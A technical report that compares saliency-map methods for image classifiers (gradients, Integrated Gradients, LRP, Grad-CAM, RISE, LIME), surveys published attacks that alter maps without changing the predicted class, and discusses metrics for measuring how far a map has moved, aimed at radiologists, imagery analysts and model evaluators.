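# Choosing saliency maps for image analysts: which methods hold up under adversarial testing

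## Saliency maps and what image analysts use them for

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is a heatmap that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes pixel values and returns a score for each category it has learned, such as "pneumonia" or "cargo truck". The category scores don't show which parts of the image produced them. An explanation method computes a saliency map from the model and the image.

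Several kinds of image analysts now work with classifiers. Radiologists search X-rays and scans for disease. Imagery analysts look for vehicles, aircraft and construction in pictures from satellites and drones, or in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radar echoes. Surveillance operators follow people from one camera to the next. This report also counts people who evaluate vision models as image analysts, although they use saliency maps to judge the model rather than the scene.

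A saliency map may influence where an analyst looks. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a network that predicts a medical condition from an image and shows the doctor which part of the image led to the prediction. The doctor could then learn the model's weaknesses and compensate for them. They expected this benefit but did not measure it.

A saliency map may also affect whether an analyst accepts a classification. Surveillance systems that match people across cameras can confuse two people who look alike. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes maps that highlight details distinguishing the two, such as a shirt logo or shoe colour, so that an operator can use them to check a proposed match.

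The decision with the widest consequences is whether to field a model at all. Hu and colleagues imagine two detectors that find aircraft in overhead imagery. One relies on wings and engines, the other on shadows the aircraft cast in the training images. Both score well on test images from the same source, but the second fails when the shadows are gone. A saliency map might reveal the difference beforehand. To test this idea on real models, they compared two detectors on VisDrone, a collection of about 10,000 drone images. The detectors had fairly similar accuracy (30.8 and 25.9 on mean average precision, a standard detection score), but the maps for pedestrians centred on the head and feet for one model and on the torso for the other. The maps therefore showed a difference that the accuracy figures did not. They did not establish which model would cope better with new imagery, and Hu and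 colleagues leave open whether any measurable quality of a map predicts that.

### XAITK-Saliency and JATIC

The software behind that comparison, XAITK-Saliency, is an open-source toolkit from the company Kitware. It grew out of an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and is now part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops software for testing AI models across the US Defense Department. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the aim is to replace separate testing tools with ones that work together. JATIC began under the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 and said that existing programmes would continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

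XAITK-Saliency makes many altered copies of an image, usually by covering parts of it, and then turns the resulting changes in the model's output into a heatmap. Such methods are called "black-box" because they need only the model's outputs. "White-box" methods also need its internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training). According to XAITK-Saliency's introduction, black-box methods are more practical for testing because evaluators often cannot access a model's internals.

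That preference limits what the toolkit offers. Slides from CDAO, the programme's parent office, list both black-box and white-box techniques in the wider XAI Toolkit (*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, 2024). However, xaitk-saliency's *Implementations* lists only occlusion, RISE and related methods. An evaluator who wants Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients needs another tool, such as Captum, an open-source library that covers many white-box methods.

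### How the methods compute a map

In what follows, x is the image, xᵢ is one of its pixels, and S(x) is the model's score for the class in question.

**Gradient and Input × Gradient.** The oldest of the gradient methods, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the class score:

Gradientᵢ = |∂S(x)/∂xᵢ|

Input × Gradient multiplies the signed derivative by the pixel's own value:

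Input × Gradientᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, that product is exactly the pixel's contribution to the score. But the product is zero wherever the pixel's value is 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the map can never highlight the ball, however much the classifier depends on it.

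**Integrated Gradients.** A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and a score can level off there. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-pixel example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is Input × Gradient, although the pixel is the only thing that raised the score. Their remedy is to start from a neutral baseline image x′, usually all black, and add up the gradients along the straight line from there to x:

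Integrated Gradientsᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise. In general, the pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x′). However, a pixel that matches the baseline still scores zero, which matters in radar images because shadows are dark. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, advise caution about any claim about how a network uses shadows, because many of the methods they tested work with a black image.

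**SmoothGrad.** Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient itself fluctuates sharply from one image to a nearly identical one, and they proposed averaging it over noisy copies:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ Gradient(x + noiseₖ)

Each noiseₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. They found that a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest pictures. They judged the results by eye because there was no known correct answer, so "clearest" means most coherent to a person. The same averaging also works with other gradient-based methods.

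**LRP and DeepLIFT.** Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the class score at the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron k divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In the simplest rule,

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σₗ zₗₖ) · Rₖ

where zⱼₖ is the activation of neuron j times the weight of its connection to k. The total stays constant from layer to layer, up to bias terms, until it reaches the pixels. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the image with its response to a baseline. For each neuron it computes a multiplier, the change in output divided by the change in input, and chains the multipliers back to the pixels:

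DeepLIFTᵢ = mᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP and DeepLIFT because the chain rule holds for gradients but not, in general, for the finite differences these methods use. Two networks that give identical outputs for every possible image can therefore receive different maps. When an evaluator uses either method to compare two models, some of the difference between the maps may come from how the networks are built rather than from what they compute.

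**Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.** These methods work on a late layer of a convolutional network, the standard type for images. Such a layer consists of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each feature map Aᵏ by the average gradient of the class score over its cells, adds the maps together and keeps the positive part:

Grad-CAM = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ), with wₖ = the mean of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over the grid

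The result is a soft blob when enlarged to the size of the image, because the underlying grid in common networks has only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, too few to show fine detail. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, which keeps small or repeated objects from fading out of the map.

**Occlusion, RISE and LIME.** Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced, slides a patch across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position:

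Occlusion(patch) = S(x) − S(x with the patch covered)

RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, in *RISE*, covers random parts of the image all at once. With N random masks mₖ, each of which leaves a pixel visible with probability p,

RISEᵢ = (1/(N·p)) · Σₖ S(x · mₖ) · mₖ(i)

so a pixel scores highly if the model tended to keep its confidence when that pixel was visible. Too few masks leave traces of chance. In the object-detection version that OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* demonstrates on a picture of a person, 200 masks give a blurry map with stray shadows, and 1,000 bring out the face, arms and foot. The covering colour matters as well. Black patches barely disturb a detector that looks for white objects on a dark background, and white ones may imitate the object, so the tutorial recommends the average colour of the dataset.

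LIME divides the image into regions, switches random combinations of them off, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σₖ φₖzₖ

Here zₖ is 1 if region k is visible and 0 if not, and the coefficient φₖ is the region's score. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The quality of the map depends heavily on how the image is divided into regions. When Bauer and colleagues applied KernelSHAP, an extension of LIME, to radar images of vehicles, the square regions straddled vehicle and background, and the maps were noisy.

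The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. According to xaitk-saliency's *Concepts of Saliency and Explainability in AI*, a typical white-box method needs a single forward and backward pass, meaning one run of the network and one computation of gradients, while the inventors of RISE used up to 8,000 masked copies of an image. The range for Integrated Gradients below is from Sundararajan and colleagues. The SmoothGrad figure is based on the finding by Smilkov and colleagues that maps changed little beyond 50 samples.

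| Method | What it needs from the model | Approximate runs for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Input × Gradient | Gradients, hence the weights | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| LRP | Weights, and a rule for each type of layer | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | The same, plus a baseline image | 2 forward and 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Feature maps and gradients at one late layer | 1 forward and 1 backward |
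| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 50 forward and backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients, plus a baseline image | 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | 1 per patch position; about 1,850 for 3-pixel tiles on a 128 by 128 image |
| RISE | Outputs only | 1,000 to 8,000 |
| LIME | Outputs only | Hundreds to thousands |

The difference matters for a satellite archive, though hardly for a single X-ray. OpenTeams advises running XAITK-Saliency only on selected images of interest, partly for this reason and partly because a person has to interpret each map.

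### Stability, faithfulness and localisation

Three properties decide what a map is worth, and people often run them together.

*Stability* is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly. Many papers call it robustness. Bauer and colleagues measure it by perturbing an image several times, recomputing the map and averaging the differences.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately the map reflects what the model's output depends on. A common test covers random sets of pixels and checks whether covering the sets with the highest total saliency lowers the class score the most.

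*Localisation* is how well the highlighted pixels fall on the object or region that carries the evidence. In practice, this is a region that a person or a segmentation program has outlined. If the outline contains n pixels, one measure is the share of the map's n highest-scoring pixels that lie inside it.

A map can have any of these without the other two. Take again the classifier that recognises an aircraft by its shadow.

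- Stable only: an explanation method paints the same bright disc in the top left corner of every image. Nothing could be more stable, but the disc has no connection with the classifier and usually misses the aircraft.
- Faithful only: the classifier reads the front half of the shadow when the ground is slightly brighter than some threshold, and the rear half when it is slightly darker. Near the threshold, an accurate map jumps from one half to the other after a change in brightness that nobody would notice. It never touches the aircraft.
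- Localised only: a method finds the outline of the aircraft and highlights a small patch inside it, and the choice of patch shifts with the slightest change in pixel values. Every map lands on the aircraft, and none gives any hint of the shadow.

Localisation is the property most likely to mislead, since a map that sits on the target looks correct. Bauer and colleagues argue that it should be treated as information about the model, not as a measure of the explanation method's quality. They computed maps for networks that classify military vehicles in radar images. For VGG16, a large network, the maps concentrated on the vehicle and not its shadow. For the much smaller MnasNet, the difference between vehicle and shadow was less clear. If the maps are faithful, that is a useful finding about MnasNet, and analysts who marked the method down for poor localisation would miss it.

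It is hard to establish that a saliency map is faithful. In the same experiments, plain gradient maps scored low on faithfulness for all six networks. MnasNet's maps were among the less faithful under most methods but did much better under Input × Gradient, so a faithfulness score applies to a particular combination of method and model. The tests also have a weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that removing pixels may make an image unlike anything in the training data, and the network's score for it may fall for that reason alone. They could find no empirical test that separated this effect from a misbehaving model or explanation method.

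### Who or what might change the map

How much stability an analyst needs depends on the threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, can change and wants.

An attacker who can alter the image might supply the imagery or tamper with it on its way to the analyst. An explanation attack aims to change the saliency map while keeping the predicted class, for instance to draw a reader's eye away from the part of a scan that matters. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) write this condition as f(x) = f(x′) but h(x) ≠ h(x′), where f is the model, h is the explanation method and x′ is the altered image. The attacker works within a perturbation budget, the largest change they may make, which is often a cap ε on the change to each pixel. Anani and colleagues instead limit the overall distance between the two images, the square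 root of the summed squared pixel changes. Some attackers have the model's weights and know the explanation method, while others can only submit images and observe outputs. An attacker who knows which defence or smoothing is in use can design an adaptive attack around it.

**An attacker who can alter the model**, such as a supplier, might adjust the weights so that predictions stay the same but the maps look more reassuring. In the aircraft example, the maps would show wings instead of shadows. Anani and colleagues also list poisoned training data and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. This attacker faces no limit on pixel changes, and the main constraint is that the model must still pass its accuracy tests. Checking whether maps stay stable under small image changes gives little protection here, because a model built to produce the same reassuring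 map every time would pass easily. The threat matters most to evaluators who decide whether to accept a model from outside.

Haze, sensor noise, compression and a change of scanner can all alter an image's pixels without an attacker. Kitware's other contribution to JATIC, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, simulates this kind of degradation for specific sensors. When Smilkov and colleagues moved an image a short way along one random direction, the gradient at a single pixel swung widely, even though the change was too small for a person to see and the image was still classified correctly. Random noise is still a milder test than an attacker who searches for the most damaging change within the same size limit. Bauer and colleagues use an averaged stability measure that describes typical perturbations, so a good result is evidence about degraded images but little evidence about deliberately altered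 ones.

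## How a small change to an image can change the map but not the classification

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, wrote the explanation attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker chooses the pixel changes δ:

maximise D(h(x), h(x + δ))

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and class(x + δ) = class(x)

D is a number that grows as two maps become less alike, h is again the explanation method, and ε is again the perturbation budget. In their survey of more than 50 papers, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first attack on explanation methods.

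The classification counts as unchanged if the top class stays the same, so an attack can succeed even if the model's confidence falls from 95% to 55%. Some later tests also require every class probability to stay nearly constant. This requirement matters if the analyst sees a confidence figure next to the label, because an odd drop might reveal the attack.

In an ordinary adversarial attack, a small change to the image makes the model misclassify it. An analyst can often catch the error by looking at the image. An attack that changes the map but leaves the class correct is harder to notice. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) imagine a model that correctly labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, with a map that highlights a clinically irrelevant region. The doctor might then doubt a correct diagnosis or misread the evidence for it. Babadi and Karimipour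 did not test this on doctors. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) point out that whether such an attack deceives someone also depends on the person's expertise and what they use the explanation for.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose that an image has only two pixels and that the model's score is the value of the brighter one:

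f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

At (1.00, 0.99), the score is 1.00. A slight change in x₁ changes the score by the same amount, while a slight change in x₂ doesn't affect it. The gradient is therefore (1, 0), and the map assigns all the importance to the first pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.01, to (0.99, 1.00), leaves the score at 1.00 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the map now assigns all the importance to the second pixel.

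Several other methods also reverse. Input × Gradient goes from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00). Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same values because, for each image, the same pixel stays brighter all along the straight line from black to that image. Occlusion goes from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) because covering the brighter pixel lowers the output by only 0.01, as the output then depends on the other pixel. These small scores suggest that either pixel alone would have given nearly the same output, but many heatmaps scale their colours to the highest score, which would hide this.

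Both gradient maps are accurate, as they were for the classifier that switches between the two halves of an aircraft's shadow. But an analyst who sees two nearly identical images with the same score will expect nearly identical maps.

Many image classifiers contain thousands of similar switches, called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. The two-pixel function is a small ReLU network, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The score of such a network is piecewise linear, which means its graph is made of flat facets joined at sharp edges. The gradient is constant on each facet and jumps at the edges, so a small step across an edge can change the map abruptly and barely affect the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives this as the geometric intuition behind explanation attacks.

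### The first experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted to know whether the same thing happens in a real classifier. They first scaled each map so that its pixel scores added up to 1. Writing R(x)ᵢ for the scaled score of pixel i, they gave the attacker different aims by changing D:

- **Demote the top k pixels.** The attack lowers the total importance of the k pixels that scored highest in the original map: D = −Σ R(x + δ)ᵢ, summed over those pixels.
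- **Move the centre of mass.** The centre of mass C is the average position in the map, weighted by importance. The attack moves it as far as possible: D = ‖C(x + δ) − C(x)‖. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this aim because the centre of mass often captures the user's attention.
- **Fill a chosen region.** The attack concentrates importance in an area that the attacker has picked: D = Σ R(x + δ)ᵢ, summed over that area. This aim appeared in the 2019 conference version of the paper.

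An attacker who wants to hide a lesion would use the demotion attack, but one who wants to draw the reader to a specific area elsewhere in the image would need the region attack.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, had classified correctly. For comparison with the attacks, it added random noise that moved every pixel up or down by exactly ε, the most an attack could change any pixel.

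With ε = 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, noise alone left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks were far more effective than noise, and the maps changed significantly even at ε = 2. Ghorbani and colleagues plotted these results as curves and gave no figures in the text. Integrated Gradients maps changed least under both noise and attack. In three examples shown in the paper, the network's confidence in its classification rose while the map became meaningless.

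Random noise changed which pixels ranked highest but left the overall shape of the map much the same, so an analyst would see less change than the noise result suggests. The centre-of-mass attack did change the shape. A radiologist who uses the map only for a rough location, such as "somewhere in the lower left lung", might therefore be fairly safe from sensor noise but not from a deliberate attack. Someone who relies on a handful of bright pixels could be misled by either.

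SqueezeNet dates from 2016, and these percentages should not be taken as estimates for a current classifier. The lasting contribution is the test itself.

### Copying the map of another image

The attacks on SqueezeNet mostly spoiled the original map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder task: make the map match a picture chosen in advance. Their attacker minimises

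‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered image and p is the network's full output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second holds the output still, and γ sets the balance between them. In one demonstration, the target was a block of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated. The resulting heatmap spelled it out.

The systematic test used randomly drawn pairs of ImageNet photographs. One photograph in each pair was altered until its map matched the other's, so a picture of a dog could end up with the map of a cat. The test covered 100 images for each of six explanation methods on VGG-16. Four were the gradient, Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP. The other two were Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, and Pattern Attribution, which multiplies the network's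 weights by patterns learned from training images.

All six methods produced maps that closely resembled the targets. Every altered image kept its class, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001, so an analyst would not have noticed the attack from a confidence figure beside the label. The attack worked about as well against gradient maps on three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121), and it also worked against LRP on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs.

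An attack that produces a map belonging to another photograph is stronger evidence against a method than a falling overlap score, because that map can look sensible. A map that only breaks up under attack may look wrong, so the analyst may ignore it. If someone hostile could have altered the image, the analyst has little reason to trust a map from any of these six methods just because it looks sensible.

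Dombrowski and colleagues set no fixed cap on the change to each pixel, so their results do not show what an attacker could achieve at a given ε. They checked afterwards, with similarity measures and by eye, that the altered images stayed close to the originals. They also did not test Grad-CAM or any method that covers parts of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists Grad-CAM among the methods that Dombrowski's and Ghorbani's groups manipulated, but neither group tested it. The evidence against Grad-CAM comes from other work, including an attack by Subramanya and colleagues that Baniecki and Biecek list.

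### Why the score can stay still while the map moves

For a small change δ, two approximations describe what happens to the score S and to its gradient:

change in score ≈ ∇S · δ

change in gradient ≈ H δ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how the gradient at each pixel responds to a change in any pixel. In a purely linear classifier, H is zero and the gradient map is the same for every image, so no attack can change it.

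The attack also needs a δ that makes Hδ large and ∇S · δ close to zero. This is possible when the direction that changes the gradient fastest is roughly perpendicular to the direction that changes the score fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that they were generally close to perpendicular. This is unsurprising, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

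The number of pixels matters too. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a model with a single neuron, S = g(w · x), where w holds the weights and g is a smooth curve. The relative change in each pixel's gradient is

(w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

If every pixel moves by ε in the worst direction, w · δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of fixed overall length, that sum can grow as the image gets larger, so many invisible changes add up to a large one. This fits the finding that the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs. However, the single neuron explains only part of the problem. Changing its input multiplies the gradient at every pixel by the same factor, so the relative importance of the pixels stays the same. The change that most affects the gradient also moves the score. A network needs more parts before a change to the image can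 rearrange the map while the score stays constant.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the images that receive exactly the same score form a surface, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. An attacker who walks along the contour never changes the score, and the uphill direction turns only where the contour bends. If it bends sharply, a few steps are enough to turn the uphill direction and change the gradient map. The total turn cannot exceed the sharpest bend multiplied by the distance walked.

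In symbols, let n(x) = ∇S(x)/‖∇S(x)‖ be the gradient map scaled to length 1. For two nearby images p and q with the same score,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

where λ is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, d(p, q) is the distance along the surface and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The remaining symbol, β, belongs to softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

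softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus rounds off the corner in ReLU, heavily at a low β and almost imperceptibly at a very high β. The theorem applies to softplus networks whose gradient does not shrink to zero near the images in question.

The two-pixel example illustrates the bound. Its rounded version, x₂ + softplus(x₁ − x₂), has a largest curvature of β/√2, or about 0.71β, and the two images are about 0.014 apart.

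| β | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Actual change in n | Largest change the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 | About 1.0 |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.41 | More than 10 |

At β = 1,000 the bound is useless because it exceeds 2, the most that two arrows of length 1 can differ. For a true ReLU network, β is in effect infinite, so the bound gives no limit. At β = 1 the map hardly changes, which is why Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing as a remedy. But the smoothed map divides the importance almost equally between the pixels, which the original function does not do near either image.

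The theorem limits how much the map can change. It does not prove that an attack will reach that limit, or that a successful attack exists for a given image. It covers only the gradient method, but Dombrowski and colleagues suspect that something similar holds for LRP and related methods, because those behaved similarly in their experiments.

### How much the attacker must know

The attacks on SqueezeNet and VGG-16 used the networks' gradients, which meant they needed the weights. Baniecki and Biecek found that most published attacks assume the model is a neural network and exploit this, for example by following its gradients. An analyst might hope that keeping the weights secret is enough protection.

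An attacker can manipulate a saliency map without access to the network's internals if they can submit images and see the maps that come back. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) altered images so that their maps resembled chosen target maps, using only the class probabilities and the map returned for each image. Their method tries random variations of an image and keeps moving towards those that work best, without computing a gradient. They tested it on gradient, Input × Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT maps, using four pairings of network and dataset with 100 pairs of images each. The attack was allowed 50,000 queries per image, which the operator of a monitored system would have a good chance of noticing.

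*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) avoids the long search. Its attack finds the class that the model ranks second, takes an image of that class, and blends faint traces of that image's most important pixels into the original in a single step. The paper presents this as the first attack that needs no access to the model, but that overlooks the work of Vitrack Tamam and colleagues. The real advance is the single step. The attacker still needs to see predictions and maps, needs a supply of images from the other class, and gives up control over what the new map will show.

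Pesce and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. They measured the total difference between the original image's map and the altered image's map as a percentage of the original map's total. Identical maps score 0%, and scores can exceed 100%. The figures below are for one of their milder settings, in which the second image contributes 3% of each affected pixel's value. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several baselines.

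| Network and method | Map change, attack | Map change, random noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 56.4% | 45.7% | 1.47% | 0.62% |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 49.0% | 41.9% | 1.45% | 0.62% |
| ViT-B16, gradient | 57.7% | 30.3% | 0.93% | 0.29% |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 88.6% | 41.1% | 1.44% | 0.29% |

On ResNet-18, noise alone produces most of the change in the maps. When the attack altered only the top 1% of the second image's important pixels, noise moved the DeepLIFT SHAP maps further than the attack did (15.1% against 11.5%). The attack also altered the images more noticeably than noise did, according to a standard measure of visual similarity. The evidence that the attack does more than noise is stronger for ViT-B16, where it moved the maps about twice as far.

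A robust classifier does not guarantee robust maps. Pesce and colleagues found that the transformer ViT-B16's predictions generally shifted less than ResNet-18's under the attack, but its maps were easier to disturb. At stronger settings the attack was much more noticeable, and the average change in confidence sometimes exceeded 10%. These averages also don't show whether every image kept its class.

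Attackers who can't see a model's weights can also prepare the altered image on a different model. Babadi and Karimipour tried this with three versions of CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a written description. The maps in their study show how closely each patch of the image matches the text. Their attack uses gradients, which anyone can compute because CLIP's weights are public. On ImageNet, the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack fell to between 0.45 and 0.55, where 1 means no change, and no class probability moved by more than 0.004. The maps changed much less on Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, where the overlap stayed between 0.73 and 0.87.

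When Babadi and Karimipour prepared images on one version of CLIP and tried them on a larger one, the overlap was 0.63. The attack was weaker but still moved the map. A classifier built on a public model may therefore be vulnerable even if its owner never releases the final weights, although they tested transfer only within the CLIP family.

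## Measuring how far a saliency map has moved

Ghorbani and colleagues counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels stayed on top, while Pesce and colleagues added up the differences between the two maps. Neither figure converts into the other, and two scores can give opposite verdicts on the same maps. A strip of six pixels is enough to show why:

A = (0, ½, ½, 0, 0, 0)

B = (0, 0, ½, ½, 0, 0)

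Map B is map A moved one pixel to the right.

### What each score counts and what it ignores

**Top-k intersection** is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that the two maps have in common:

top-k intersection = |S ∩ T| / k

S and T are the sets of the top k pixels before and after the change, and the score is the fraction of those k pixels that the two sets share. With k = 2, if map A has pixels 2 and 3 on top and map B has pixels 3 and 4, the score is 0.50. The score ignores how far a pixel moved, how important it was and everything outside the top k. The score expected by chance also varies with k and the size of the image. Two unrelated maps of a 227 by 227 photograph share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels by chance, while two unrelated maps of a 28 by 28 digit share about 13% of their top 100.

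**Spearman rank correlation** ranks every pixel by importance and compares the two rankings. If there are no ties,

Spearman = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the change in pixel i's rank and n is the number of pixels. It ignores the size of the scores, so a faint background pixel counts as much as a bright one. Suppose that a map has 50,000 pixels and the brightest 1,000 keep their exact order while the rest change places at random. The correlation falls to about 0.06, although an analyst might see no difference.

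**Structural similarity (SSIM)** comes from research on image quality. It compares average brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and then averages the results. For windows a and b,

SSIM = (2μ(a)μ(b) + c₁)(2cov(a, b) + c₂) / ((μ(a)² + μ(b)² + c₁)(var(a) + var(b) + c₂))

where μ is the mean and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. A window that is black in both maps scores a perfect 1, so a map with a few bright spots on a black background can keep a high average after every spot has moved.

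**The ℓ2 distance** is the square root of the summed squared differences between two maps, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)². If a bright spot moves far enough that it no longer overlaps its old position, the ℓ2 distance is the same however far it moved.

**The spatial agreement score ρ** tolerates small shifts. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, because they consider two maps similar if they highlight neighbouring pixels. The calculation has three steps:

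1. Blur each map by replacing every pixel with the mean of the 3 by 3 square around it.
2. Divide each blurred map by its total, so that its pixels add up to 1.
3. Subtract the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from 1.

In symbols,

ρ = 1 − ½ Σ aᵢ log₂(aᵢ/mᵢ) − ½ Σ bᵢ log₂(bᵢ/mᵢ)

where a and b are the normalised maps and m is their average. With base-2 logarithms, ρ runs from 0 to 1. Without the blur, A and B score 0.50, the same as their top-2 intersection. A three-pixel blur that treats everything beyond the strip as 0 turns them into

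A: (1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 0, 0)

B: (0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 0)

and ρ rises to about 0.79.

Because the maps must be converted to distributions, ρ ignores their overall scale and can't handle negative scores, which mark evidence against the class. Repetto and colleagues keep only the positive scores. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) does the same, using a similar measure to compare models' maps with records of where people looked. An attack that changed only the negative scores would not affect either measure.

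The table below shows map A moved further along the strip. SSIM here uses a single window and sets both constants to 0. The last row gives the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one map into the other. Work here means the amount of importance moved multiplied by the distance it travels. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists this distance among several other measures.

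| Score | Moved 1 pixel | Moved 2 pixels | Moved 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 intersection | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| SSIM | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| ℓ2 distance | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ρ without blur | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| ρ with blur | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Earth mover's distance | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Only the last two rows have different values for shifts of two and three pixels. On a longer strip, the blurred ρ would reach 0 at a shift of four pixels and stay at 0 for larger shifts.

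Which number matches an analyst's judgement depends on how much of the image each pixel covers. On an X-ray 224 pixels wide, a shift of one pixel is less than half a percent of the width. A radiologist would probably call the two maps identical, so 0.79 is closer than 0.50 but still too low. But if the six cells belong to a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid, each one covers 32 pixels of the X-ray's width. A shift of one cell could then move the highlight from a nodule to the healthy tissue beside it, and even 0.50 might be too high. A small shift could also move the highlight off a truck that is only a few pixels long in a satellite image. The width of the blur should therefore depend on the smallest shift that would change where the analyst looks. Repetto and colleagues used a 3 by 3 blur on medical images 224 pixels wide, which allows for only very small shifts.

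### Why ℓ2 distances cannot rank explanation methods

Multiplying every score in maps A and B by ten would raise the ℓ2 distance between them from 0.71 to 7.1, but the heatmaps would look the same once their colours were rescaled. Raw maps from different explanation methods also differ in scale because they use different units. A gradient is a rate of change, while Integrated Gradients divides up a difference in class score.

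Scaling every map to a maximum of 1 removes that problem, but the ℓ2 distance still depends on how many pixels a map highlights. Suppose one method highlights 500 pixels and another highlights 20,000, all at full brightness. If the sparse map moves to an entirely new place, 500 pixels go dark and 500 others light up, so the distance is √1,000, or about 32. If just a tenth of the dense map moves, the distance is √4,000, or about 63. The dense map looks twice as unstable, although 90% of it stayed where it was.

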